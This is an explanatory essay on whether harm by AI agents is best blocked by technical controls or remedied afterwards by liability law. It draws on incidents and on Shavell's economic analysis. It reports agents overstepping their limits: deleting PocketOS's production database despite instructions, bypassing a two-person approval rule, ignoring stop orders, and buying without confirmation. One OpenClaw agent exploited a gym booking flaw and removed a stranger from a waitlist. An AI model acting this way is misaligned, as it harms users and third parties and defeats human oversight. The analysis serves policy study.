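# Harm by AI agents: blocking it beforehand or remedying it in law afterwards

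## The points at which harm by an AI agent can be prevented or remedied

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that carries out a task over several steps, with little human involvement between them, using tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a computer's command line. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots by whether they interact directly with the world. An agent can buy goods or make a phone call itself, while a chatbot gives its user text. An agent's mistake can therefore cause a loss before any person knows about it.

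Whoever deploys an AI agent can set how much it does between human decisions. The same model can be configured to require approval at every step or to report only when the task is over. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, found that what people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how the agent was deployed as well as on the underlying model.

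Protection against harm by AI agents comes from engineering and from law. A technical control is a mechanism in or around an AI system that limits, checks or blocks what it does. A legal remedy is what a court or agency can order because of a harm, such as damages, a fine or an injunction. Lawyers also call protections *ex ante* if they apply before the harm occurs and *ex post* if they apply after it. Discussions of AI agents often treat technical controls as the ex ante protection and legal remedies as the ex post one.

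### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live customer database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the database. The deletion happened on Friday, April 24, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page.

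Jer Crane, the company's founder, described what happened in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for tests, when it ran into login details that did not match. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway's servers. To do this it needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. It then sent Railway a single command to delete the volume. The volume held production data, the data that customers were using, and Railway kept the backups in the same volume, so both were gone nine seconds later.

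PocketOS's earliest chance to prevent this was to limit access. It had created the token to add and remove web domains, but the token also allowed its holder to delete volumes. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab disputed part of this in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the company offered narrower tokens, down to a single project and environment, and that PocketOS held the broadest kind. He conceded that the process of creating a token did not make the choice obvious. A token tied to the staging environment would probably have stopped the agent, but none of the tokens Abdelwahab lists is restricted to one kind of operation, such as changing domains.

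The next chance to prevent the harm was a check on the command itself. A blocking control checks a proposed action and can block it before it takes effect. Railway's programming interface had no such control for deletions and ran any command that came with a valid token. The agent had written instructions not to run destructive commands that the user had not requested, but it sent the command anyway. Crane called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing" and asked for confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, for instance by text message or email. But a confirmation rule also needs tight access limits. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Amazon's agent Kiro was working with the high-level permissions of an engineer. Two people were supposed to approve any change to production, but Kiro got around that rule, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about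 thirteen hours.

A check of this sort suits only some harmful actions. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) sets four conditions for a strong candidate: the control can observe the event before it happens, the rule for judging it is definite enough, the interruption to work is tolerable, and later review would come too late. Deleting a production volume easily meets the first three, because it is a single named command that developers seldom need. Nobody at PocketOS could have known on that Friday whether it met the fourth.

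A person could not realistically have noticed the command, understood it and intervened in the nine seconds after it went out. A person who is watching also needs a stop order that works. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user told the agent to run nothing, and the agent acknowledged the order but then ran more commands. Railway could have allowed time to intervene by delaying the deletion. Its dashboard, the web page through which people manage their servers, already delayed every volume deletion by 48 hours, but its programming interface deleted volumes at once. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so the same delay would have left him nearly two days to cancel the deletion. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

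Restoration from a copy came next, in two stages. PocketOS first restored the most recent backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them, and Crane spent the day helping those firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway then recovered the database. Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was back "with all their data", and explained that Railway keeps separate off-site backups against disasters and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also reported an apparently complete recovery and quoted Crane's April 27 announcement of it.

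Crane had described the event as the destruction of his data, but the data turned out to be recoverable. Recovering the files was a reversal, which removes a loss. For the hours wasted that weekend and any missed rentals, the only remedy left was compensation, where the loss remains and someone pays for it. A claim for damages belongs here, at the last point where harm can be remedied. Crane wrote on the Saturday that he had contacted legal counsel, and he blamed both Cursor and Railway. The rental firms might also have claims. They are third parties to the agent's actions because they neither used nor provided it, though their contracts with PocketOS would give them an obvious first basis for a claim.

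### Damages, injunctions and the standard of care

Damages are money that a court orders one party to pay for another's loss. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a court can grant one before any loss occurs. As Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* points out, the law imposes liability on people and institutions, not machines, so a claim over the PocketOS deletion would have to name a company or person.

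The standard of liability determines what the claimant must prove. Under negligence, a defendant is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. If PocketOS sued Railway for negligence, it would have to show that a careful cloud company would not have let one unconfirmed command delete a customer's database. Under strict liability, a defendant is liable however careful it was, so the dispute would be mainly about what caused the loss. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely under current law to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

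A negligence case is therefore largely about technical controls. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a standard that requires an agent to describe any high-risk act and obtain confirmation before carrying it out. It counts irreversible acts and acts that affect third parties as high-risk. The PocketOS deletion affected third parties and looked irreversible when the agent carried it out. A court that adopted this standard would treat the missing confirmation as a design defect.

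### Early law and late technology

The usual pairing of technology with prevention and law with the aftermath covers only two of the four possibilities.

| | Before the harm (ex ante) | After the harm (ex post) |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Mandatory safeguards and testing, licenses, injunctions against a threatened harm | Damages, fines, bans on further use |
| **Technology** | Limited access, blocking controls, requests for confirmation | Restoration from a copy, rollback of an agent's actions, logs |

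The law can help prevent harm by requiring safeguards in advance. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) includes licensing and tests before deployment among the preventive measures open to lawmakers. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) says that review after the fact may be "structurally insufficient" for irreversible actions, such as changes to production databases. The law would then require confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, a means of undoing them where feasible, and limits on automation that the deploying company can adjust. These requirements apply only where irreversible outcomes would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so they probably wouldn't cover the loss of car bookings.

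The law can also act before harm occurs, through an injunction, but someone must be able to carry it out. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examined harmful AI systems and what would have stopped them. It found that most cases lacked the legal authority to stop the harm, but that agentic systems usually lacked the technical means. A 48-hour delay on deletions would have helped PocketOS a great deal, whereas a judge's order would have been no use during those nine seconds.

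Some technical measures work after an agent has acted, by repairing harm or recording what happened. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which void or undo an agent's actions, and channels for reporting incidents. They also propose identity binding, which ties an agent's actions to a person or company, as a license plate ties a car to its owner. This gives a claimant someone to sue, though it doesn't repair the harm itself. One mechanism can also work both before and after harm. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a control that intercepts an action, checks it against policy, and issues a signed, timestamped record whether it allows or blocks the action. If the control wrongly allows an action, the record can still help a court establish what happened.

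Damages also belong in both columns. Curl and Rozenshtein note that damages compensate people after a harm, while the threat of having to pay them gives companies a reason to prevent it. For an injured person, compensation matters most. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a survey of responses to AI incidents, found that penalties included fines, prosecutions and bans, but only compensation gave direct material help to the people affected.

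### The thesis in a weak and a strong form

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that remedies after the harm are insufficient for AI agents. In its account, law changes human conduct because a person who breaks a rule loses money, liberty or standing, remembers the loss, and acts differently next time. A company learns in the same way through the people who run it. The paper argues that this feedback is missing for an AI agent. Liability falls on a responsible person after the act, if anyone can find that person, and they cannot supervise each act at machine speed. The agent itself has no body, assets or feelings in the conventional sense for a sanction to affect. The paper concludes that nobody has yet shown that a later penalty changes what the agent goes on to do.

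The PocketOS case supports the premise about speed but fits the premise about sanctions less well. Railway changed its interface for every customer within days, and the change protects them against later agents whether or not those agents have learned anything. A sanction can work through the companies that set the conditions under which agents act. However, Railway acted after a very public complaint and before any court had ruled, so the case is evidence that companies respond to pressure but only weak evidence that they respond to liability.

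The argument can lead to two quite different conclusions. In its **weak form**, the thesis holds that law needs technical controls alongside it. Blycha and colleagues take this view. They want a public register of agents, as well as legal terms that software can check before each act, and they want both connected to the existing courts. Curl and Rozenshtein also expect an effective system to need a combination of prevention and response. They add that prevention may be essential where harm happens fast, and that if the law waits, victims bear the harm first and must then seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which discusses a proposal to design AI systems that obey the law, also favors combining the two, on the ground that liability often falls short in high-stakes settings where violations are hard to detect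 and legal immunities limit redress.

In its strong form, the thesis holds that technical controls should replace legal remedies. The idea is older than AI agents. *Blockchain Technology as a Regulatory Technology* (2018) described a tendency among companies and public institutions to replace laws, which the state enforces after a breach, with software rules that make a breach difficult in the first place. It also warned that legal language is ambiguous so that judges can fit it to the case, while whoever turns it into code fixes one interpretation for everybody. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) adds that people may lose some of their ability to invoke legal remedies. Its example is the attack on TheDAO, an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. If the code is the law, a flaw that produces unexpected behavior is a feature of the code, and nobody has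 done anything wrong.

That difficulty applies to PocketOS. The deletion was valid under the rules of Railway's software because the command carried a token with the necessary permissions. Calling it a wrong requires a standard from outside the software, such as what the token's owner had meant to allow. For a similar reason, Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, treats the ability to contest rules enforced by code as an important part of accountability. Contesting a rule requires some body other than the code to hear the complaint.

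The strong form also requires more foresight than engineers are likely to have. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that even sophisticated preventive measures cannot reliably anticipate harms that emerge only in real use, and that a system relying on prevention alone is therefore insufficient. Railway's engineers had foreseen that a customer might delete a volume by accident, and had built a 48-hour delay for people who clicked a button. They had not extended the delay to an agent with a stray token and an older route into the system. Negligence law requires less foresight. As Blycha and colleagues explain, a defendant need only have been able to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about.

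## How liability deters harm, and when it deters too little

In the economic theory of law, the main purpose of liability is to give people and companies a reason to prevent harm, even if no regulator inspects them. Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School argues in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) that private and social insurance could compensate accident victims about as well as lawsuits, at lower cost. On that view, liability is worth having only if it prevents enough harm to justify the cost of running it.

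### The choice of care

In the simplest version of the theory, one party may cause harm and can spend money beforehand to make it less likely. Let *x* be the spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of harm at that level of care, and *h* the size of the harm. Society bears the cost of care plus the expected harm, *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*, and the best level of care minimizes this sum. In one of Shavell's examples, an accident would cause a loss of 100. Its probability is 15% with no care, 10% with moderate care costing 3, and 8% with high care costing 6. The totals are 15, 13 and 14, so moderate care is best, even though high care would prevent more accidents.

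Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its own care and for the harm it causes. Its costs are then the same as society's, so it chooses the best level of care out of self-interest, and no court or agency needs to know what that level is.

Suppose a firm plans to let an AI agent manage its customers' records. For $50,000, it can narrow the agent's access and test the agent on a copy of the data, which cuts the chance of a $10 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. Expected harm falls from $100,000 to $20,000. That $80,000 reduction exceeds the $50,000 cost, so a firm that would have to pay for the whole loss will take these precautions.

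Real firms may not expect to pay for all the harm they cause. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) writes *q* for the probability that someone sues after a harm and *y* for the firm's assets. A firm cannot pay more than it owns, so it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)·*q*·min{*h*, *y*}, where min{*h*, *y*} is the smaller of the harm and the firm's assets. If *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*, the firm has too little incentive to take care.

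| Situation | What the care saves society | What it saves the firm | Does the firm spend $50,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million harm, firm can pay, victims always sue | $80,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Firm has only $5 million | $80,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Firm can pay, but victims sue half the time | $80,000 | $40,000 | No |
| Victims sue half the time, damages doubled | $80,000 | $80,000 | Yes |
| Firm has only $5 million, damages doubled | $80,000 | $40,000 | No |
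| $2 million harm, firm can pay, victims always sue | $16,000 | $16,000 | No, and rightly |

The firm with $5 million is judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay the damages a court would award. It would need $6.25 million for the care to be worth buying. A rich firm would buy the same care only if victims sued more than 62.5% of the time, so it skips the care if they sue only half the time. Doubling the damages corrects the rich firm's incentive but not the poor firm's, because the poor firm could not have paid even the original sum.

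These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that took reasonable care owes nothing, so taking care saves it the entire expected award. If a court would count the $50,000 safeguard as reasonable care, buying it would save the firm with $5 million 1% of that sum, or $50,000. The rich firm that faces suit half the time would save the same amount. Both would break even, so negligence deters slightly better than strict liability when payment is uncertain, provided that courts judge care correctly. If they don't, firms may spend too much on care. In Shavell's example, a firm that takes the ideal amount of care still has a one-in-three chance that a court will wrongly find it careless. Extra care costing 2 would reduce that chance to 5%, so the firm buys it even though it prevents only 1 of expected harm.

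### Who knows the risk

In this theory, the alternative to liability is safety regulation, meaning rules that an authority enforces whether or not harm has occurred. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, says the choice between them depends on four factors: whether the authority or the private parties know more about the risk, whether injurers could pay in full for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to administer. He concludes that liability suits the typical accident, and that serious hazards to health or the environment call for regulation.

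A regulator who can't see each firm's circumstances has to set one standard for all firms. In Shavell's model, the best single standard is the care that suits the average risk, which is too strict for safer firms and too lax for more dangerous ones. If the regulator requires the $50,000 safeguard from a firm whose agent could cause a loss of only $2 million, expected harm falls by $16,000, so the rule wastes $34,000. Liability would have left that firm free to decline the safeguard. If the rule covers some firms whose agents could cause a $10 million loss and others whose agents could cause a $2 million loss, it saves more than it costs only when the $10 million group makes up more than 53% of the total, even if none of the firms would otherwise have taken any care.

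The case for liability applies fairly well to firms that deploy agents, because the size of a loss depends on what the agent can reach, and the firm is usually best placed to find that out. But the firm may not check. PocketOS, for example, kept a token with far broader permissions than it needed.

A developer can observe how often a model ignores an instruction across many customers, but not what each customer stands to lose. Shavell extends his economic model to cases of divided knowledge, where only the firm knows one part of the harm and only the regulator knows another part, which is common to all firms. Firms that underestimate the common part take too little care, even if they can pay for the harm and victims always sue. With AI agents, the common part would be the AI model's reliability, which its developer probably knows better than any regulator does.

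Individual users know the least about the harm their agents could do. Kyle Logue, a law professor at the University of Michigan, writes in *In Praise of (Some) Ex Post Regulation* (2016) that the owners of a small roadside hotel may run it well without understanding how much the lack of a modern fire-safety system could harm other people, and that the fire authorities probably understand this better. Someone who gives an agent the passwords to several shopping accounts is in much the same position as the owners.

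Logue thinks the case for liability is strongest against large, sophisticated companies that know more than the government and can pay damages. The biggest AI developers nearly fit that description. But Logue accepts the legal scholar Brian Galle's warning that executives may discount damages that will fall due after they have left. Negligence law can also discourage a developer from investigating a hazard because, as Shavell points out, a company's first research into a risk may supply evidence that it had a chance to remove the risk.

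### Firms and people who cannot pay

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic case of the judgment-proof problem. Young companies with little money can serve thousands of users cheaply, so a single systematic error could cause losses many times larger than their assets. The same is true of other small firms that deploy agents widely. Individual users may be even less able to pay for the harm they cause, because a person with modest savings can run an agent capable of damaging a large company's systems.

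Large developers can also cause more harm than they could pay for, so liability gives them the least incentive to take the precautions that would matter in the worst cases. Shavell's example is the owner of a nuclear power plant who could add another concrete shell around the reactor core. The shell would matter only in a catastrophe costing far more than the owner is worth, so the threat of damages gives the owner little reason to build it. If a safeguard protects only against a loss ten times a company's value, liability provides about a tenth of the proper incentive to adopt it.

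A company can also arrange to have little to lose, for instance by moving its assets into a holding company. *How to Count AIs* (2026) raises a similar concern by proposing to place AI agents in limited-liability entities, which it calls A-corps. The paper responds that limited liability still leaves some liability, since existing doctrines can hold the owners of such entities liable. It adds that where a person could not practicably have prevented an agent's harm, making that person pay deters nothing. This is right about how much care people take, but it overlooks their decision to use the agent at all. Under strict liability, someone who can't make an agent safer still has a reason to use it less or choose a different one. The paper does accept that experience may show that owners need to bear more of the liability.

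One remedy is vicarious liability, under which one party pays for harm done by another, as employers do for their employees. It works best when the party that pays has more money than the one that did the harm and some control over it. Shavell contrasts a large construction company, which can supervise a small plumbing subcontractor, with a homeowner who hires a national pest-control firm and can't judge its work. A person who uses a big developer's agent resembles the homeowner, so making the user pay would achieve little. A developer that supplies its model to a start-up is closer to the construction company, but only if it can see how the start-up has set up the agent.

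Another remedy is to charge for the risk in advance. Logue imagines a product with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 million injury, which is an expected harm of $100 per unit. A maker with $2 million in assets treats liability as a cost of only $20 per unit, but it could easily afford a tax of $100 on each one. Similarly, the $5 million firm could afford an annual charge of $100,000 without the safeguard and $20,000 with it, which would give it the full $80,000 incentive.

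Liability insurance can produce the same difference in price without a tax authority. If an insurer covers the whole $10 million and can check whether the safeguard is in place, the fair premium is $100,000 without it and $20,000 with it. But the firm has little reason to buy the policy, because insurance and the safeguard together would cost it $70,000, while its expected liability with neither is $50,000. Unless the firm is unusually averse to the risk of ruin, it will insure only if the law requires it.

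In Shavell's analysis, whether such a requirement helps depends on what insurers can observe. An insurer can see whether a building has fire extinguishers and lower the premium accordingly, but it can't easily see how carefully the staff handle flammable materials. If insurers can't observe care, compulsory full coverage makes matters worse, because the $5 million firm no longer has any of its own money at risk. Economists call this weakening of care moral hazard. *Acting with AI* raises it as an objection to relying on insurance alone, and proposes tying liability to verification of the limits placed on an agent. An insurer can inspect an agent's permissions, as it can the extinguishers, but how employees word their instructions to the agent is harder to monitor.

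*Acting with AI* reports that insurers have started to sell policies written for AI risks. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), brokers also generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the kinds of AI harm seen so far. This helps victims but does less to deter harm, because a general business policy priced without regard to an agent's permissions gives the firm no reason to narrow them. Compulsory insurance also makes insurers gatekeepers. Logue points out that the requirement amounts to a ban if no insurer will cover an activity, and that most American states have created special pools for drivers whom private insurers reject.

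### Harm that leads to no lawsuit

A person or firm that causes harm may avoid being sued because the victim cannot identify them or because suing costs too much. AI agents make identification harder. A deploying firm's customers at least know whom they dealt with, but someone harmed by a stranger's agent may not know who its user or developer is.

The textbook correction is to multiply the damages by one over the probability of punishment. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the multiplier principle. In its example, a violation has a one-in-four chance of being punished, so the ideal penalty is four times the harm. Some judges have begun to accept the principle as a reason for punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, for purposes of deterrence, courts should ordinarily award such damages only if the injurer had a significant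 chance of escaping liability.

American courts mostly use a different test, awarding punitive damages for malice or conscious disregard of others. A developer whose agents did hard-to-trace harm through ordinary carelessness would therefore probably pay only normal damages when a victim sued. A court applying the multiplier would also have to estimate how many similar harms never reached any court. Larger awards can also exceed what a firm can pay. Suppose a firm with $12 million is sued half the time it causes the $10 million harm. It could pay ordinary damages in full, but if the court doubled them, it could pay only $12 million of the $20 million. Taking care would then save the firm $48,000 on average, less than the $50,000 the care costs, so it would still not take care.

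Multiplied damages also give the few victims who sue far more than they lost. Shavell proposes that the state collect the excess as a fine, which leaves the injurer's incentive unchanged.

### What enforcement costs

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Many of the American studies that Shavell reviewed in 2002 found that the costs of the liability system approached or exceeded the sums that victims received. Suing an AI developer is likely to be expensive, since the parties may need experts to argue about how a model was tested, but one judgment on a design can affect every customer. Claims against a deploying firm may be simpler if a contract sets out its duties. Claims against individual users will often cost more to bring than they recover.

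Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, argues that negligence is inherently cheaper to enforce than regulation, because a court examines conduct only after harm, while a regulator checks it whether or not harm follows. In his example, a restaurant fire would cause $100,000 of harm, a $2,000 sprinkler system cuts the risk of fire from 4% to 1%, and verifying that a restaurant has the system costs $500. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each. Under negligence, restaurants install sprinklers to avoid an expected liability of $4,000. Fires then happen 1% of the time, so the expected cost of checking is $5 per restaurant.

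Random inspections narrow the cost gap between regulation and negligence but don't close it. If the penalty is $100,000, the regulator has to inspect at least 2% of restaurants to make the sprinklers worth installing, at an average cost of $10. Negligence is still cheaper because a restaurant that skips the sprinklers raises its own chance of being examined from 1% to 4%. That threat is enough to make restaurants install them, so few are actually examined.

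Courts can therefore consider more details. Shavell mentions paper decorations hung too close to hot halogen lamps, which a court would consider after a fire but a fire code might omit. The stray token at PocketOS is a similar detail.

The argument assumes that examining conduct costs the same before and after harm. This may not hold for AI agents, because software can test some safeguards cheaply, while a trial over the same safeguards could be costly. If 1% of cases end in an accident, negligence has the advantage over a regulator that checks everyone only as long as a court's examination costs less than 100 times as much as an inspection. Against a regulator that inspects 2% at random, the court's examination must cost less than twice as much as an inspection. Shavell also acknowledges that difficulty in proving who caused a harm weakens negligence but not regulation, and that injurers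 who cannot pay weaken negligence more than regulation. For example, a restaurant with only $10,000 in assets faces an expected liability of $400 and will not buy the sprinklers.

### A purchase of eggs

In February 2025 Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He described the result in a column that the NZ Herald republished. Operator needed his logins for grocery services, which also gave it access to the credit cards he had saved there. It found eggs for $5.99 on one site with a $20 minimum order, then moved to Instacart. While Fowler was away from his computer, it bought a dozen there for $13.19, plus a tip, a priority charge and other fees. The total was $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*. OpenAI's rules required Operator to get confirmation before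 buying anything. The company said the agent had made a mistake and it was working on stricter confirmation requirements.

Nobody would hire a lawyer over a $31 purchase of eggs. In Shavell's general example, the loss is 100 and a lawsuit costs 200, so the victims never sue and the injurer has no reason to take even a very cheap precaution. This hardly matters for a single purchase of eggs, and a lawsuit would waste more than it saved.

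When one fault harms many people, a lawsuit has more public value, but each victim has no more reason to bring one. If Operator had made the same mistake for 100,000 users, they would have lost about $3.1 million in total, and one correction by OpenAI could have prevented all of it. Yet each user would still have only $31 to gain by suing. Multiplied damages are not a realistic answer here, because if one user in 10,000 sued, the multiplier principle would call for an award of about $314,000 for a $31 loss.

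OpenAI responded to Fowler, a newspaper columnist, without a lawsuit, but most users can't publicize their complaints that way. The company has kept the rule that Operator broke. According to AARP, an American organization for older people, OpenAI says that ChatGPT will ask permission before a purchase, but acknowledges that risks remain.

Class actions are the main legal remedy for small losses spread across many people. One claimant sues on behalf of everyone with the same complaint, and the group shares the cost. If a lawsuit cost $1 million to bring, 100,000 users would each pay $10, so a $31 claim would be worth pursuing and the developer would again have to account for the full $3.1 million in losses. Small claims courts and public support for legal costs, both of which Shavell mentions, also make small claims more practical, but each victim must still start a separate case.

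A class action requires sufficiently similar claims, which may be hard to show when agents act on individual instructions. Fowler had asked Operator only to find eggs, but had also told it that it could add more to check the final price. Another user might have written something closer to permission to buy, and a developer could argue that a court would have to read each conversation separately.

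## Harm that a court can compensate but not undo

A successful lawsuit usually ends in a payment. Someone who lost $31 on unwanted eggs would probably be content to get $31 back, but a parent who lost the only photographs of a child would not be content with any sum. This difference is the starting point of another argument for technical controls, which applies even if every victim sues and every defendant can pay:

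1. AI agents take some actions that nobody can undo.
2. Some of these actions finish before a person can intervene.
3. Compensation does not replace what the victim lost.
4. Protection against these actions must therefore come before the act.

The premises have to hold for the same action. An agent can buy a pair of headphones in a second, but its user can usually send them back. An agent that deletes a large archive file by file may do permanent damage, but a person watching may have time to stop it.

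### Reversal and compensation

A reversal puts whatever the agent changed back into the state it would have been in if the agent had not acted, and if the reversal is complete, no loss remains to be valued. Compensation leaves the change in place, so someone has to put a value on the loss and may get it wrong.

Compensating a harm and undoing it are almost the same for a refundable purchase. If an agent buys unwanted headphones for $80 and the shop takes them back for a full refund, the refund undoes the purchase. If the agent's developer compensates the user with $80 instead, the user is no worse off, because any $80 is as good as any other. The refund does not make up for the time the user spends on the return, and it is available only until the shop stops accepting returns.

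Wang and colleagues describe a user who asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to clean up a desktop. The user could not see which files it was removing until a folder with about 15 years of family photographs had disappeared. If a copy of such a folder survives elsewhere, restoring it fully reverses the loss, because a digital copy is as good as the original. If no copy survives, a court can only award money, and it has no good way to set the amount because family photographs have almost no market value and nobody can easily check what the family says they were worth.

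A leaked secret does less lasting harm if its owner can change it. Microsoft's Copilot kept returning stored content, including access keys and internal software, from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Replacing a key nearly undid the harm if nobody had used the old one, but an owner could not make someone forget software they had read. Most leaked personal information is like the software in this respect. In another incident that Wang and colleagues collected, someone got a financial firm's agent to export 45,000 customer records by disguising the request as routine administration. The firm could compensate those customers but could not make their details private again.

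Death cannot be reversed, and the person who died cannot be compensated. Any money goes to relatives or to the estate. Wang and colleagues include the death of a Tesla driver whose car drove under a truck while its Autopilot system was steering. His hands had been on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, despite 13 warnings. His death fits the premises about permanence and compensation, but it's a poor example of an action too fast for anyone to prevent. He had many chances to resume control, and he probably didn't take them because he had been driving this way for months without incident.

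### What 695 incidents record

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University searched two public collections of incidents, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for 98 named agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the original news reports. They excluded 135 that did not involve an agent, 52 that involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the failure did not arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it, which left 695. They also examined a random 280 of the records the search had not selected and found 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, or roughly a quarter of the relevant ones.

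They then coded each incident for autonomy. They classed 453 as low-autonomy, meaning the user took part in every contribution the system made, and 242 as high-autonomy, meaning the agent led the work while the user delegated the task, approved proposals or only observed. The low-autonomy group includes many conversations with ordinary chatbots.

The researchers also sorted the failures into 12 "failure modes" and assigned each incident as many as its sources supported. To test the method, two of them coded 139 incidents separately. Their agreement was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes, where 1 is perfect agreement.

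Two of the modes are directly relevant to the argument. "No timely intervention" means a failure was visible but nobody had a meaningful opportunity to stop the action before it took effect. "No effective repair" means the people affected could not undo the action, correct the outcome or obtain a meaningful remedy. The percentages below are shares of each column's total.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy (453) | High autonomy (242) | All incidents (695) |
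|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | 6 (1.3%) | 54 (22.3%) | 60 (8.6%) |
| No effective repair | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (8.3%) | 42 (6.0%) |

Wang and colleagues warn that these counts cover failures that became public and do not measure how common each kind is in use. They draw no conclusion from the differences in size. The public record may overrepresent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories from the English-language press, and it rarely includes mistakes that a company caught internally. It also spans 2016 to 2026, with most of the high-autonomy incidents in the later years, so comparing the two groups partly means comparing old systems with new ones.

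The argument depends only on some actions being too fast for a person to stop, and the 54 cases are ample evidence of that. Speed isn't the only obstacle. A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw start deleting her email, and repeatedly ordered it to stop from her phone, with no effect. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 emails. Wang and colleagues put this under a separate mode for failed attempts to intervene, which has another 42 incidents.

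The evidence on permanence is weaker, because "no effective repair" includes harm that a company could have corrected but didn't. Copilot, for instance, falsely described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. Microsoft removed the false result, but it returned three days later. The mode may also leave out harm that was permanent, since neither collection has a field for whether anyone could undo the outcome, and news coverage often stops before repairs are finished. The number of irreversible harms in the set could therefore be higher or lower than 42.

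### A deleted drive and a lost place in line

One of the study's main examples of failed repair is a deletion by Antigravity, Google's software for programming with AI agents. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) dates it to November 27, 2025. The user, a Greek photographer who gave his name as Tassos M, was building a program to sort his pictures by rating. Antigravity tried to clear the project's cache, a store of temporary files, but ran the command on the top level of his D: drive instead of the project folder. The command deleted everything on the drive without sending it to the Recycle Bin, and it included an option that turns off Windows's confirmation prompt.

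Tassos had also turned on Turbo mode, which lets Antigravity run commands without asking the user, according to The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025). He accepted part of the blame and put the rest on the software's creator for "designing a system with zero guardrails against obviously dangerous commands". Google said it was investigating.

Wang and colleagues write that there was nothing left to restore from and that attempts at recovery largely failed. This is true of the drive, but The Register reports that Tassos had already backed up most of the lost files on another one, so most of them were recoverable even though the deletion was irreversible. Whether an action does permanent harm depends partly on what exists elsewhere, and the person harmed may not know this at first. The PocketOS deletion also looked permanent for two days. When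 an agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's database in 2025, Replit's platform reported that restoring it was impossible, but the customer then restored it with a rollback.

In the study's other main example, the harm fell on a stranger. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waitlist and could not put the member back. This is the Australian fitness-class case reported in the news in August 2026. The study cites the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* (2026), which names the user as Andrew Bird and links to the Australian broadcaster ABC's report on him.

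Bird had asked his agent, which ran on OpenClaw, to book popular morning classes. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that the agent found a security flaw that let it book months further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked whether it could move him up a waitlist. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, the agent replied that it had tested this by removing the person in first place "and it actually went through", which moved Bird from fourth to third. When he told it to undo the removal, it answered, "Bad news – I can't add them back".

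The evidence for the removal comes mainly from Bird and his agent's messages. Many readers doubted his story because he works for a company that sells AI products to businesses. His own article was more cautious than the later coverage. In *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, he wrote that the agent could remove other members from the waitlist, but he did not describe it doing so. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) nevertheless treated the report as a useful warning. It noted that the user had not explicitly approved the removal, and advised people to limit agents to low-risk tasks and review their actions, especially where other people may be affected.

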